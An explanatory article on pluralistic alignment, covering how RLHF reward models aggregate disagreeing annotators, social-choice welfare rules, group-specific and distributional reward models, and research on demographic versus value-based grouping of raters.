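# Training AI on many reward functions so that no group is badly served

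## How a single reward model handles disagreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers and say which they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use RLHF to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the standard approach for the most advanced models.

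The people who compare answers often disagree. Some want a short answer and others a thorough one, and whole communities disagree about politics or religion. Ordinary RLHF still gives each answer a single score, so the training procedure settles these disagreements, usually in a way nobody chose. Researchers in *pluralistic alignment* look for ways to preserve the variation in preferences. Much of their vocabulary comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

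### From comparisons to a trained model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the procedure for language models. OpenAI later used the procedure to build InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that work.

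The work started with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This produced a competent starting model.

Reward fitting comes next. For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response *y* and returns a number *r*(*y*). An assumption called the Bradley-Terry model connects the numbers to people's choices:

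P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = e^*r*(*y*) / (e^*r*(*y*) + e^*r*(*y′*)) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*t*)

Under this formula, the predicted choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. The formula predicts an even split when the rewards are equal, a 73% chance that people choose the higher-reward response when the gap is 1, and an 88% chance when it is 2. The researchers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)).

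In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers now call it a *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the ones with high scores. Left alone, this process tends to find odd answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, the quantity to maximise is

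average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved and β sets the price of moving them.

### Disagreement as noise

Suppose 80% of the comparisons favour a blunt answer over a gentle one. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.39. Every annotator might pick the blunt answer four times out of five, or four annotators in five might always pick it while the fifth never does. These two very different populations produce the same pooled data, and therefore the same fitted rewards.

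The formula itself describes the first population: one true score, with human error scattered around it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, spell out the assumption, which is that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noisy readings of a common truth. When the second population is the real one, fitting the reward is already a way of combining preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the pooled preference as a weighted sum,

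P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = Σ η_*g* × P_*g*(*y* preferred to *y′*)

where P_*g* is the preference rate within group *g* and η_*g* is that group's share of the feedback. A single reward model learns the left-hand side. The group rates on the right are gone by the time training starts, and a group that supplied few comparisons has little influence on the result. Chakraborty and colleagues went on to measure what a minority loses this way. Others have identified the voting rules hidden in the procedure: Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, tie it to the Borda count, while Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a limiting case has the same expected effect as letting a randomly picked labeller decide.

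The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which gives some idea of how much disagreement a single reward model can lose. To limit costs, most comparisons were given to only one labeller each, so the data seldom contain conflicting verdicts on the same pair. Ouyang and colleagues also found some support for pooling the labels. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and checked the predictions on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out, slightly below the 72.4% for the groups in training. But all five groups came from one screened team of mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, so the test is weak evidence about people whose values differ more. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that a model should always follow the average labeller, and suggested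 that when a text affects a minority group, that group's labellers might need extra weight.

Policy training can then widen the gap the reward model has learned. With the KL penalty in place, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β). If the blunt and gentle answers start out equally likely and the blunt answer's reward is higher by log 4, the trained policy gives the blunt answer 80% of the time at β = 1, which happens to match the annotators' preferences. At β = 0.25 the odds become 256 to 1, and the gentle answer appears in fewer than one response in 200, even though annotators preferred it in one comparison in five. Halpern and colleagues call the general phenomenon preference collapse.

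### What else a model could do with disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced much of the field's current terminology, including three kinds of pluralistic model. An *Overton* pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerable* model answers faithfully from whatever viewpoint someone asks it to take. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a target population would. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton response covers wide expansion, expansion with exemptions and no change. A steerable model told to prioritise access for people with limited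 mobility argues consistently from that priority. If the population splits 50, 30 and 20 per cent over the three options, a distributional model gives each answer in the same proportion.

Each kind has its own difficulty. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and too wide a range gives fringe claims false balance. Someone also has to decide which viewpoints a model may adopt. A model that copies a population's opinions also copies the harmful ones, in proportion to how common they are. Wu and Bodhwani add that a distributional claim means little without a named reference population, because errors can cancel. In their example, two equally large groups choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities still correctly predicts an overall split of 50 to 50.

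Sorensen and colleagues also offer evidence that ordinary alignment training makes models worse at matching the distribution of people's answers. They gave survey questions to several models before and after this training and measured the distance between the models' answers and people's, where zero means an exact match. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 with Google's Gemma and from 0.37 to 0.53 with the larger of two versions of Meta's LLaMA2. It also rose in nearly every other comparison. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the researchers were unsure exactly which training had produced the models. The aligned models had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as other training, so these numbers cannot isolate the effect of the reward model.

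Research since then has covered the different kinds of pluralism unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that stated a pluralistic aim and a real human population to check it against. Most dealt with steering or with matching distributions, and only four with Overton pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to train Overton pluralism into a single small model, where earlier work had combined several models.

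### Utilities and welfare functions

The roadmap also describes a test in which each member of a "jury" assigns a response a *utility*, a number for how good the response is for that person. A *group* is a set of people whose utilities are similar enough to stand in for one another. A formula called a *welfare function* combines the jury's utilities into one score. Sorensen and colleagues point out that once a developer has chosen a welfare function, ordinary reward maximisation can train a model to increase that score.

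An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. A population consists of a majority, 80% of the people, and a minority, 20%. A chatbot can give three responses to some prompt, with these utilities:

| Response | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average over people | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | **0.82** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | **0.60** |
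| C | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.77 | **0.38** | 0.45 |

The *utilitarian* rule maximises the average and selects response A, which suits four in five people perfectly but is nearly worthless to the fifth. This average weights each person equally. If it weighted the two groups equally instead, C would score highest at 0.65, followed by B at 0.60 and A at 0.55.

The product, also called *Nash welfare*, favours even shares. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, a response worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half, but it has a higher product (2 × 2 = 4, compared with 3 × 1 = 3). In the table, C has the highest product. Compared with A, it gives the majority 0.15 less and the minority 0.35 more. C still has the highest product when each group is weighted by its size.

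The *maximin* or *egalitarian* rule selects B because it makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, however much everyone else loses. Moving from C to B takes 0.25 from each member of the majority and gives 0.15 to each member of the minority, and maximin would favor B even if the minority were 1% of the population. Many other rules fall between the average and the minimum. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula with a single parameter for aversion to inequality, and Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe one that ranks utilities from lowest to highest and gives the low ones more weight.

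A *floor* requires only that every group's utility reach a set level, and the developer can then maximise something else. If the floor is 0.4 and the goal is the highest average, the chatbot should give response C, because A fails the minority and C has a better average than B. With a floor of 0.5, only B passes, and with a floor of 0.05, the choice is A. The highest floor that any response can meet is 0.6, which is also the maximin value, since maximin amounts to setting the floor as high as possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat maximin mathematically in this way, as the extreme case of a bound on harm. Sorensen and colleagues mention a looser rule, which maximises the number of people above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, this rule would prefer A or C to B and leave the whole minority below the threshold.

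Whichever of these rules we use, we can first discard any response that is worse for both groups than some alternative. The remaining responses, for which no alternative helps one group without hurting another, form the *Pareto frontier*. A, B and C all lie on it. Because a language model samples its answers, it can also run a *lottery* over them. An even chance of A or B gives the majority 0.8 on average and the minority 0.35. Both groups would do better if the model always gave C, so a good compromise, where one exists, is better than randomising between two extremes.

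These comparisons assume that one group's 0.6 means the same as another's. If the minority's utilities were doubled, C would overtake A on the average, 0.86 to 0.84, and replace B as the response with the highest minimum. The product would still select C, because doubling one group's utilities doubles every product. Vamplew and colleagues note that this insensitivity to scale is an argument for the Nash rule. The zero point is harder to determine, because Bradley-Terry choices depend only on gaps between rewards. Adding 0.5 to all the minority's utilities would change no comparison that anyone could collect. It would also leave the utilitarian ranking unchanged, but it would move the maximin choice from B to C. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero of their reward model by convention, so that the contractors' own answers scored zero on average. Such a convention is harmless with one reward model,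 but with a reward model for each group it helps to determine who counts as worst off.

### The designer's choices

Before applying any of these rules, a developer has to decide what to represent. The options include a separate reward function for each known group, a set of reward functions learned without group labels, or a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. All of these require more informative data than pooling does. Pooled comparisons split evenly when every annotator is indifferent between two responses, but also when half the annotators love the response that the other half hate. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish these cases, but two can be enough under mild assumptions about the population. Wu and Bodhwani warn that broad groups conceal differences among their members, and that narrow groups may contain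 too few respondents to support an estimate.

Aggregating people's utilities requires choosing a welfare function, weights and a scale. Ordinary RLHF makes these choices by default when it pools the comparisons. Vamplew and colleagues would instead use a reward that lists each stakeholder's utility separately, and combine the entries at the end with an explicit rule. They concede that most existing algorithms for such lists work efficiently with only a few entries, typically two to four, which is far too few to give each person in a population an entry.

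The remaining decision is whether everyone gets the same policy. If the chatbot could tell the two groups apart, it could give A to the majority and B to the minority, for an average of 0.92, which is higher than any single response achieves. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues raised the possibility of models that adapt to particular groups, but noted that a model one group endorses can still affect everyone else. Halpern and colleagues add that personal tailoring may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. Some decisions allow only one policy. Wojtowicz and colleagues test their methods on preferences about who should receive a donated kidney, and a hospital with one kidney cannot give each group the allocation it prefers.

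## Reward data from separate demographic groups

A developer who wants a reward function for each group has to know which group each judgement came from. Hu and Collier note in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) that most datasets of human judgements about text include no information about the annotators. Researchers have either collected new data or relied on the few datasets that record age, gender, ethnicity, politics or country.

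### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) described an early system of this kind, which classified online comments as toxic or harmless. The work began from the observation that testing toxicity classifiers only against majority labels overstates how well they perform. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, a classifier can score 0.95 against majority labels, but the score falls to 0.73 when the test also counts the labels of people outside the majority.

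"Jury Learning" trains a model to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. The person deploying the classifier then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system draws many juries that fit this description and predicts each juror's label. It averages the labels within each jury and reports the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

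Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries with 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors that the dataset would have supplied by default. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system predicted the jurors' labels with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

Gordon and colleagues modelled individuals to avoid treating any group as having a single opinion. The designer can still use demographic labels to select the jury of modelled individuals, which amounts to choosing the weights in a welfare function.

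### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, studied what happens when a language model learns from one group's ratings instead of another's. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a platform for online research. Each person rated five answers from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender, and the answers came from a language model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as, for example, a Republican voter or an empathetic person.

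When two people rated the same answer, their ratings differed by at least one point in 85.3% of cases. Some of these differences were linked to demographics. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. Black participants rated emotional awareness 44% higher than White participants did. Conservatives also rated it higher than liberals did, by 27.9% according to the abstract but 27% according to the body of the paper, which gives 27.9% for sensitivity. The regression estimates odds, so these percentages probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not a shift of that size on the five-point scale. Of the 20 possible links between the five dimensions and gender, age, politics and ethnicity, only seven were statistically significant.

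The researchers then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Each group in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness (about five percentage points) than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by 0.046 on the same measure. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. The effects appeared only on the dimension the models were trained on.

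The groups that rated the answers higher for emotional awareness thus produced models that showed less of it. This may be because generous ratings change a model less during training. But the models' scores came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, whose judgments matched those of human experts 85% of the time. The scores apply a single standard of toxicity and emotional awareness, so they don't show whether women would prefer the model trained on women's ratings.

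Technical choices made more difference than the choice of group. Ali and colleagues varied the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement, and measured how far each version reduced toxicity compared with the untuned model:

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
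| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The five-point scale did 22% better than the two-point scale, and keeping every rating did 53% better than taking the majority's. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful safety signal, but averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, even though it erases the record of who disagreed. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing how toxic people found an answer overall. The unanimous set was also at a disadvantage because it kept only about 15% of the answers.

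The optimisation method mattered most. On a combined dataset for toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. Group Relative Policy Optimization has the policy write several answers and rewards those that score above the set's average. It reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. DPO reduced toxicity more, by 0.243, when it was trained on toxicity alone.

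### Reward models for single countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (SCPO; Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) treats countries as the groups and produces a reward model for each one. The data come from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries scored competing answers from language models. The researchers used Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and left out the United States and Britain as the majority view.

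The method uses an existing "global" reward model, trained on broad preference data, to represent mainstream preferences. For each pair of answers that someone in Chile, for example, has compared, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the global model's two rewards into a probability that the mainstream would make the same choice. The first step, *filtering*, discards the pair if this probability exceeds a threshold, initially 0.5, because such a pair reveals little about preferences particular to Chile. Between a third and a half of the data remains.

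The second step, *weighting*, decides how much each remaining pair counts:

weight = min(e^((*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) / β), 1)

Here *r* is the global model's reward, and β controls how steeply the weight falls as disagreement grows. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.) Suppose a Chilean annotator prefers the gentle answer from the earlier example, but the global model rewards the blunt one by log 4 more, which gives the annotator's choice a 20% chance. The pair passes the filter, but at β = 1 its weight is 0.25. If the global model had given that choice a 45% chance, the weight would have been 0.82. Finally, the researchers train the global model further on the Chilean pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.

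Oh and colleagues justify the weighting by arguing that a choice far from the consensus is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view, while a mild disagreement probably reflects a real cultural difference. Although they do not assume that the global model is right, their formula gives the least weight to a country's preferences where those preferences differ most from everyone else's.

They ran the method on a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a larger one called Tülu 3. The table gives average accuracy over the seven countries, in per cent. "Contested pairs" are those on which a country's annotators disagree with the OpenAssistant model.

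| Training | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, contested pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model unchanged | 58.6 | 0 (by definition) | 62.6 |
| All of the country's preferences | 62.1 | 27.4 | 62.9 |
| Filtering only | 46.9 | 63.0 | 39.1 |
| Weighting only | 61.1 | 18.2 | 63.0 |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
| Both, with tuned settings | 63.4 | 28.7 | 61.8 |

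Filtering alone teaches a model to contradict the mainstream everywhere, which badly reduces its accuracy on ordinary questions, but adding the weights fixes this. With the OpenAssistant model, the tuned method beats ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 points on average, and the untuned version gains 6.7 points in Mexico. The choice of which pairs to discard also matters. In a separate test, SCPO's filter gave 63.7%, while discarding the same number of pairs at random gave 60.3%. But with Tülu 3, no version beats ordinary fine-tuning by more than 0.2 points.

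On the contested pairs, the version with the best overall accuracy matches the country's preference 29% of the time, barely more often than ordinary fine-tuning does. Oh and colleagues do not want a high score here, since it could mean that the model has absorbed a country's extreme views. But someone who wanted a reward model to represent Chileans' preferences where they differ from the mainstream would consider 29% a failure.

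Oh and colleagues also compared the models' rewards with answers to international opinion surveys. Average similarity across four countries rose from 83.0 to 89.7, but they had picked countries where SCPO already did well, and Australia's figure fell slightly. All the training data were in English, including those from Chile, Mexico and Israel. The researchers warn that treating a country as one group can hide minorities within it.

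### Do demographic labels pick out the right groups?

A welfare function protects the groups whose rewards are measured separately. In the chatbot example from the previous section, 20% of people get almost nothing from response A, and the maximin rule protects them by choosing B. Suppose the developer cannot tell who holds which taste and groups people by age instead. If the minority taste is equally common among young and old, both age groups get an average of 0.82 from A, and maximin chooses A. The rule would switch to C only if more than 30% of some age group shared the minority taste, and to B only above 62.5%.

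Demographic labels usually explain little of the variation in people's judgements. Hu and Collier examined ten datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Everything recorded about the raters, which in some datasets included attitudes and habits, accounted for at most 10.6% of the variance in the ratings. Differences between the texts explained far more, and 25% to 70% of the variance remained unexplained. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that training a language model on raters' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve its predictions of their ratings, but training it on their earlier ratings did.

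Some published group differences may also be artefacts of the analysis. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that race and age affected how offensive people judged Reddit comments to be. The 262 participants each rated about 50 comments, and the analysis allowed for differences between comments but not between individuals. A few harsh raters who happened to share a race could therefore look like a racial difference. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the data with a separate baseline for each rater and no longer found an overall effect of any demographic trait. The same happened with a second dataset, on hate speech. Their method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it could miss weak ones. Ali and colleagues included a baseline for each participant, which makes their group differences more credible than the older findings.

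Even where groups differ on average, their members disagree with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both men and women. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports substantial differences in values within each of five countries. Survey categories can also obscure or exclude people. To get groups large enough to study, *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) combined divorced, separated and widowed respondents and excluded anyone outside two gender categories.

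Grouping people by the values that show in their ratings can work better than grouping them by demographics. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a short description of each rater's values. Clusters built from these descriptions predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. Other researchers cluster raters directly by their choices or use no group labels.

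Demographic labels predict people's answers to some questions well. Hu and Collier found that personal characteristics, including attitudes, explained about 72% of the variance in Americans' votes for president. In the value-profile study, demographic information was more predictive than the written profiles on one dataset, a survey of political opinion, because it included party affiliation. Rankings of chatbots also differ by age. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that a model's position in one age group's ranking differs from its overall position by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

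A second reply is that the studies with weak results used categories that were too broad. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that race alone had no effect on whether raters judged a chatbot conversation unsafe, but that race combined with other factors had clear effects. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) used an index that rises above 1 when people agree more with their own group than with outsiders. The index was 1.03 for Generation Z raters and 1.38 for Black Generation Z raters. A demographic trait can also matter only for certain texts. Maurer and colleagues found that age had no overall effect, but that hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. Narrower categories contain fewer people, however, and each person belongs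 to several, so some later methods seek guarantees for overlapping groups.

The best argument for demographic labels is that they can help developers recruit a varied pool of raters, even if they predict taste poorly. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that a demographically varied pool of raters flagged social bias in generated images that experts had rated safe. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* recommends recruiting widely and recording who the raters are, so that developers can check whether any group is missing. Developers can't use value clusters for this check, because they can't assign a person to a cluster until that person has rated something.

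*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by keeping demographic groups but having a language model generate several perspectives within each. Its predicted opinion distributions were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to the real ones than those of an earlier method. Weighting all groups equally worked better overall than weighting them by size, partly because predictions were worse for groups with larger weights.

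### Whose feedback to collect

Collecting enough judgements from every group is expensive, and *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* reports that the same amount of data and training improved the match with some groups' opinions more than with others'. A cheaper option is to have a language model guess what each person would prefer, but its guesses are also more accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (October 2026), Ding, Gao and colleagues present *Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition* (WAPA), a method for sharing out the limited number of labels still collected from humans.

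Each *persona*, a person described by a profile, has a list of comparisons between two answers. For each comparison, a language model estimates the probability that the persona prefers the first answer. If the estimate is 0.8, the squared error is 0.04 if the persona prefers the first answer and 0.64 if they prefer the second. A human label reduces the error for that comparison to zero. Persona *i*'s utility *U_i* is 1 minus the average squared error over all their comparisons. It measures how accurately the training data represent the persona, whereas the utilities in the chatbot example measure how good the answers are for someone.

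WAPA adds up these utilities after passing each one through a curve, with a parameter ρ that sets how much extra weight badly represented personas receive. At ρ = 1 only the weighted average counts. The value of buying one more label is then approximately proportional to

expected error removed × *w_i* × (*U_i* + ε)^(ρ − 1)

where *w_i* is a fixed weight, which the developer can raise for a priority group, and ε is a small constant. With ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the values in the main experiments, removing a given error for a persona at 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as removing it for one at 0.85. Nobody knows the true errors before buying the labels, so WAPA estimates them from the predictions of three other language models. It buys the label with the highest estimated value, updates that persona's utility and repeats until the budget is gone. Ding and colleagues prove that this simple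 procedure finds the best possible allocation, provided the estimates are taken as given.

Ding and colleagues also consider setting a minimum for the average utility of each subgroup's members. Maximising the overall average can leave a group below its minimum even when the budget could meet every group's minimum. Suppose there is enough money to label everything for one of two equally large groups, and the language model's guesses are slightly worse for the second. The overall average is highest if the second group gets the whole budget, even if that group would meet its minimum without any labels and the first needs all of them to meet its own. They prove that whenever the budget can meet every group's minimum, there is a set of group weights under which an allocation that meets them all is optimal at ρ = 1. The theorem does not specify the weights, and other allocations that are equally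 good under them may still miss a minimum. The main experiments tested a priority group, not a set of minimums.

In those experiments WAPA obtained human labels for 20% of the comparisons. On a collection of African personas, average utility rose from 81.9% with no human labels to 90.4%, compared with 85.5% when the comparisons to label were chosen at random. For the worst-represented tenth it rose from 77.1% to 87.5%. These figures are for the plain version, with equal weights and ρ = 1. Changing ρ to −5 raised the worst-represented tenth's utility by less than 0.3 points in each of the four main collections, so the tenth gained mainly because WAPA is good at finding errors. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 points at ρ = 1 and lowered everyone else's somewhat.

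The researchers then trained policies on the resulting data. WAPA's policies recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought, while the strongest rival method recovered 50% to 59%. The welfare settings mattered much less by this stage. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, no measure of utility for the personas used in training varied by more than 0.13 points. The preferences in these tests were synthetic. The 13 people who compared the policies' written answers judged how well each answer suited a described persona rather than themselves.

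## Reward models that output a distribution

Without group labels, a developer can still preserve some of the disagreement between people by training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response, with a wider range where people disagree more. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposed such a method for RLHF and included a proof of how ordinary reward fitting handles disagreement.

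### Hidden context

*Hidden context* is anything that influences a person's judgement but is missing from the reward model's inputs. The annotator's identity is hidden context when developers pool comparisons anonymously. The annotator's instructions are hidden context when developers merge data collected under different instructions, and a lapse of attention also counts. A response *a* has a utility *u*(*a*, *z*) that depends on the hidden context *z*, but the reward model receives only *a*, so it has to give the same number whatever *z* is.

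The paper illustrates the problem with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. The company trains it on feedback from its customers, who mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, while the students who need the money lose a great deal. Some invented numbers show the size of the mistake:

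| Answer | Higher-income students (80%) | Lower-income students (20%) | Average | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the grant | 0.55 | 0 | 0.44 | **80%** |
| Includes the grant | 0.50 | 1.0 | **0.60** | 20% |

When the answer includes the grant, each higher-income student loses 0.05 and each lower-income student gains 1.0. A comparison records only which answer someone prefers, so the small loss and the large gain each count as one vote. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes therefore assigns a higher reward to the answer without the grant.

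### Why pooled comparisons produce a Borda count

With more than two responses, the fitted rewards follow a voting rule called the *Borda count*. In a Borda election, a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below them on each ballot. The equivalent for responses is

Borda count of *a* = average over all responses *b* of P(*a* preferred to *b*)

The theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* is that pooled Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses in exactly this order. The proof looks at the point where the training loss is lowest. There, a small change in any one response's reward must leave the loss unchanged, which requires that

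Σ_*b* σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) = Σ_*b* P(*a* preferred to *b*)

The left side is the number of contests the reward model predicts *a* will win, and the right side is the number *a* actually wins. Both sums can include *a* against itself, which adds one half to each. The left side is then the same increasing function of *r*(*a*) for every response, so the response with more wins must have the higher reward. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model is flexible enough to give each response any score.

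In the earlier chatbot example, the 80% majority prefers A to C and C to B, and the minority has the opposite order. The majority wins every pairwise vote, so the fitted rewards rank them A, C, B. If A's value to the majority fell from 1.0 to 0.86, its average value would drop to 0.71, below C's 0.77, but the votes and the fitted ranking would stay the same.

The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the pool. In an example from the paper, the first response is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, the second is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and the third is worth 2 to everyone. The first has the highest average and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But the second beats the third with 90%, which raises its Borda count to 0.60, against 0.57 for the first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the rule's known failures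 that it can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head contest. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards could reproduce these votes. If the first response beats the second with 60% and the second beats the third with 90%, the formula implies that the first beats the third with 93%, rather than the actual 60%. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) works out when a Bradley-Terry model can represent a population's preferences.

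Pooling is sometimes harmless. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, then under mild conditions the fitted rewards rank responses by their average utility. Muting strong preferences can be an advantage, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. However, under a Borda count, annotators can gain by misreporting what they prefer.

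No method of processing the votes can always recover the average. Suppose one response is worth 0 to everyone, while a second is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. The second has the higher average. If it were instead worth 1 to one half and −3 to the other, it would have the lower average, but the votes would still split evenly.

### Predicting a spread

Distributional preference learning (DPL) changes the reward model's output from a number to a probability distribution. The *mean-and-variance* version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for each response and treats its utility as a bell curve. When someone prefers *a* to *b*, the training loss is

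−log Φ((μ_*a* − μ_*b*) / √(*s_a*² + *s_b*²))

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model expects 92% of people to prefer the better response. Raising one of the standard deviations to 2 lowers that to 69%. A wide spread lets the model predict a close vote without moving the means together.

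The *categorical* version predicts a probability for each of ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, so it doesn't assume a bell curve. The loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that a random draw from *a*'s distribution is higher than one from *b*'s, with ties counting half. Both versions draw the two utilities independently, so neither learns that the people who dislike A are the same people who like B.

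A developer can use the predicted distributions to measure how much hidden context a dataset contains:

*r*² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

An *r*² of 1 means that the responses explain all the variation in utility. With the true utilities of A, B and C, *r*² is about 0.15, because the three averages are close together while people's opinions of A differ widely.

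The researchers tested this measure on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful of two responses and others the more harmless. At first the test failed. Most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could tell from the prompt which standard applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then fine-tuned reward models from the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2:

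| Training data | *r*², mean-and-variance | *r*², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without being given any information about it. But the categorical model's value for the harmlessness data was 0.53, the same as the mean-and-variance model's value for the mixed data, so developers can compare values only within one type of model. The machine labels are also noisy. GPT-3.5's labels matched the human annotators' labels 63% of the time when it applied the same standard.

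### Risk-averse scoring

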